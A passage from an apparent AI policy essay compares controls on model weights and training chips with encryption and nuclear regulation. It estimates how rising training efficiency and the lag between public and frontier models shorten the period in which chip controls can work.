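Once a model's parameters leak or a developer publishes them, they are as easy to copy as encryption software. But training a leading model takes a huge number of specialised chips, which governments can track and restrict, and in this respect AI resembles nuclear technology. Vermeer thinks rules similar to those for nuclear technology could suit AI that needs such resources and poses severe risks, provided countries agree about the risks. He warns that if people could make dangerous models on ordinary computers, strict controls might fail and damage the economy,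 as they did with encryption.

How quickly training becomes more efficient affects how long control over chips can work. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a model that costs $100 million to train today will cost about $1 million in a little over four years, even if chips don't get cheaper. If it becomes ten times as efficient each year, the same drop in cost will take two years.

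Faster progress also means that the same delay gives defenders with early access a larger advantage, though no more time to use it. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. With a six-month delay, the best models would have time horizons 2.8 times as long as the public ones if horizons double every four months, but 1.8 times as long if they double every seven.
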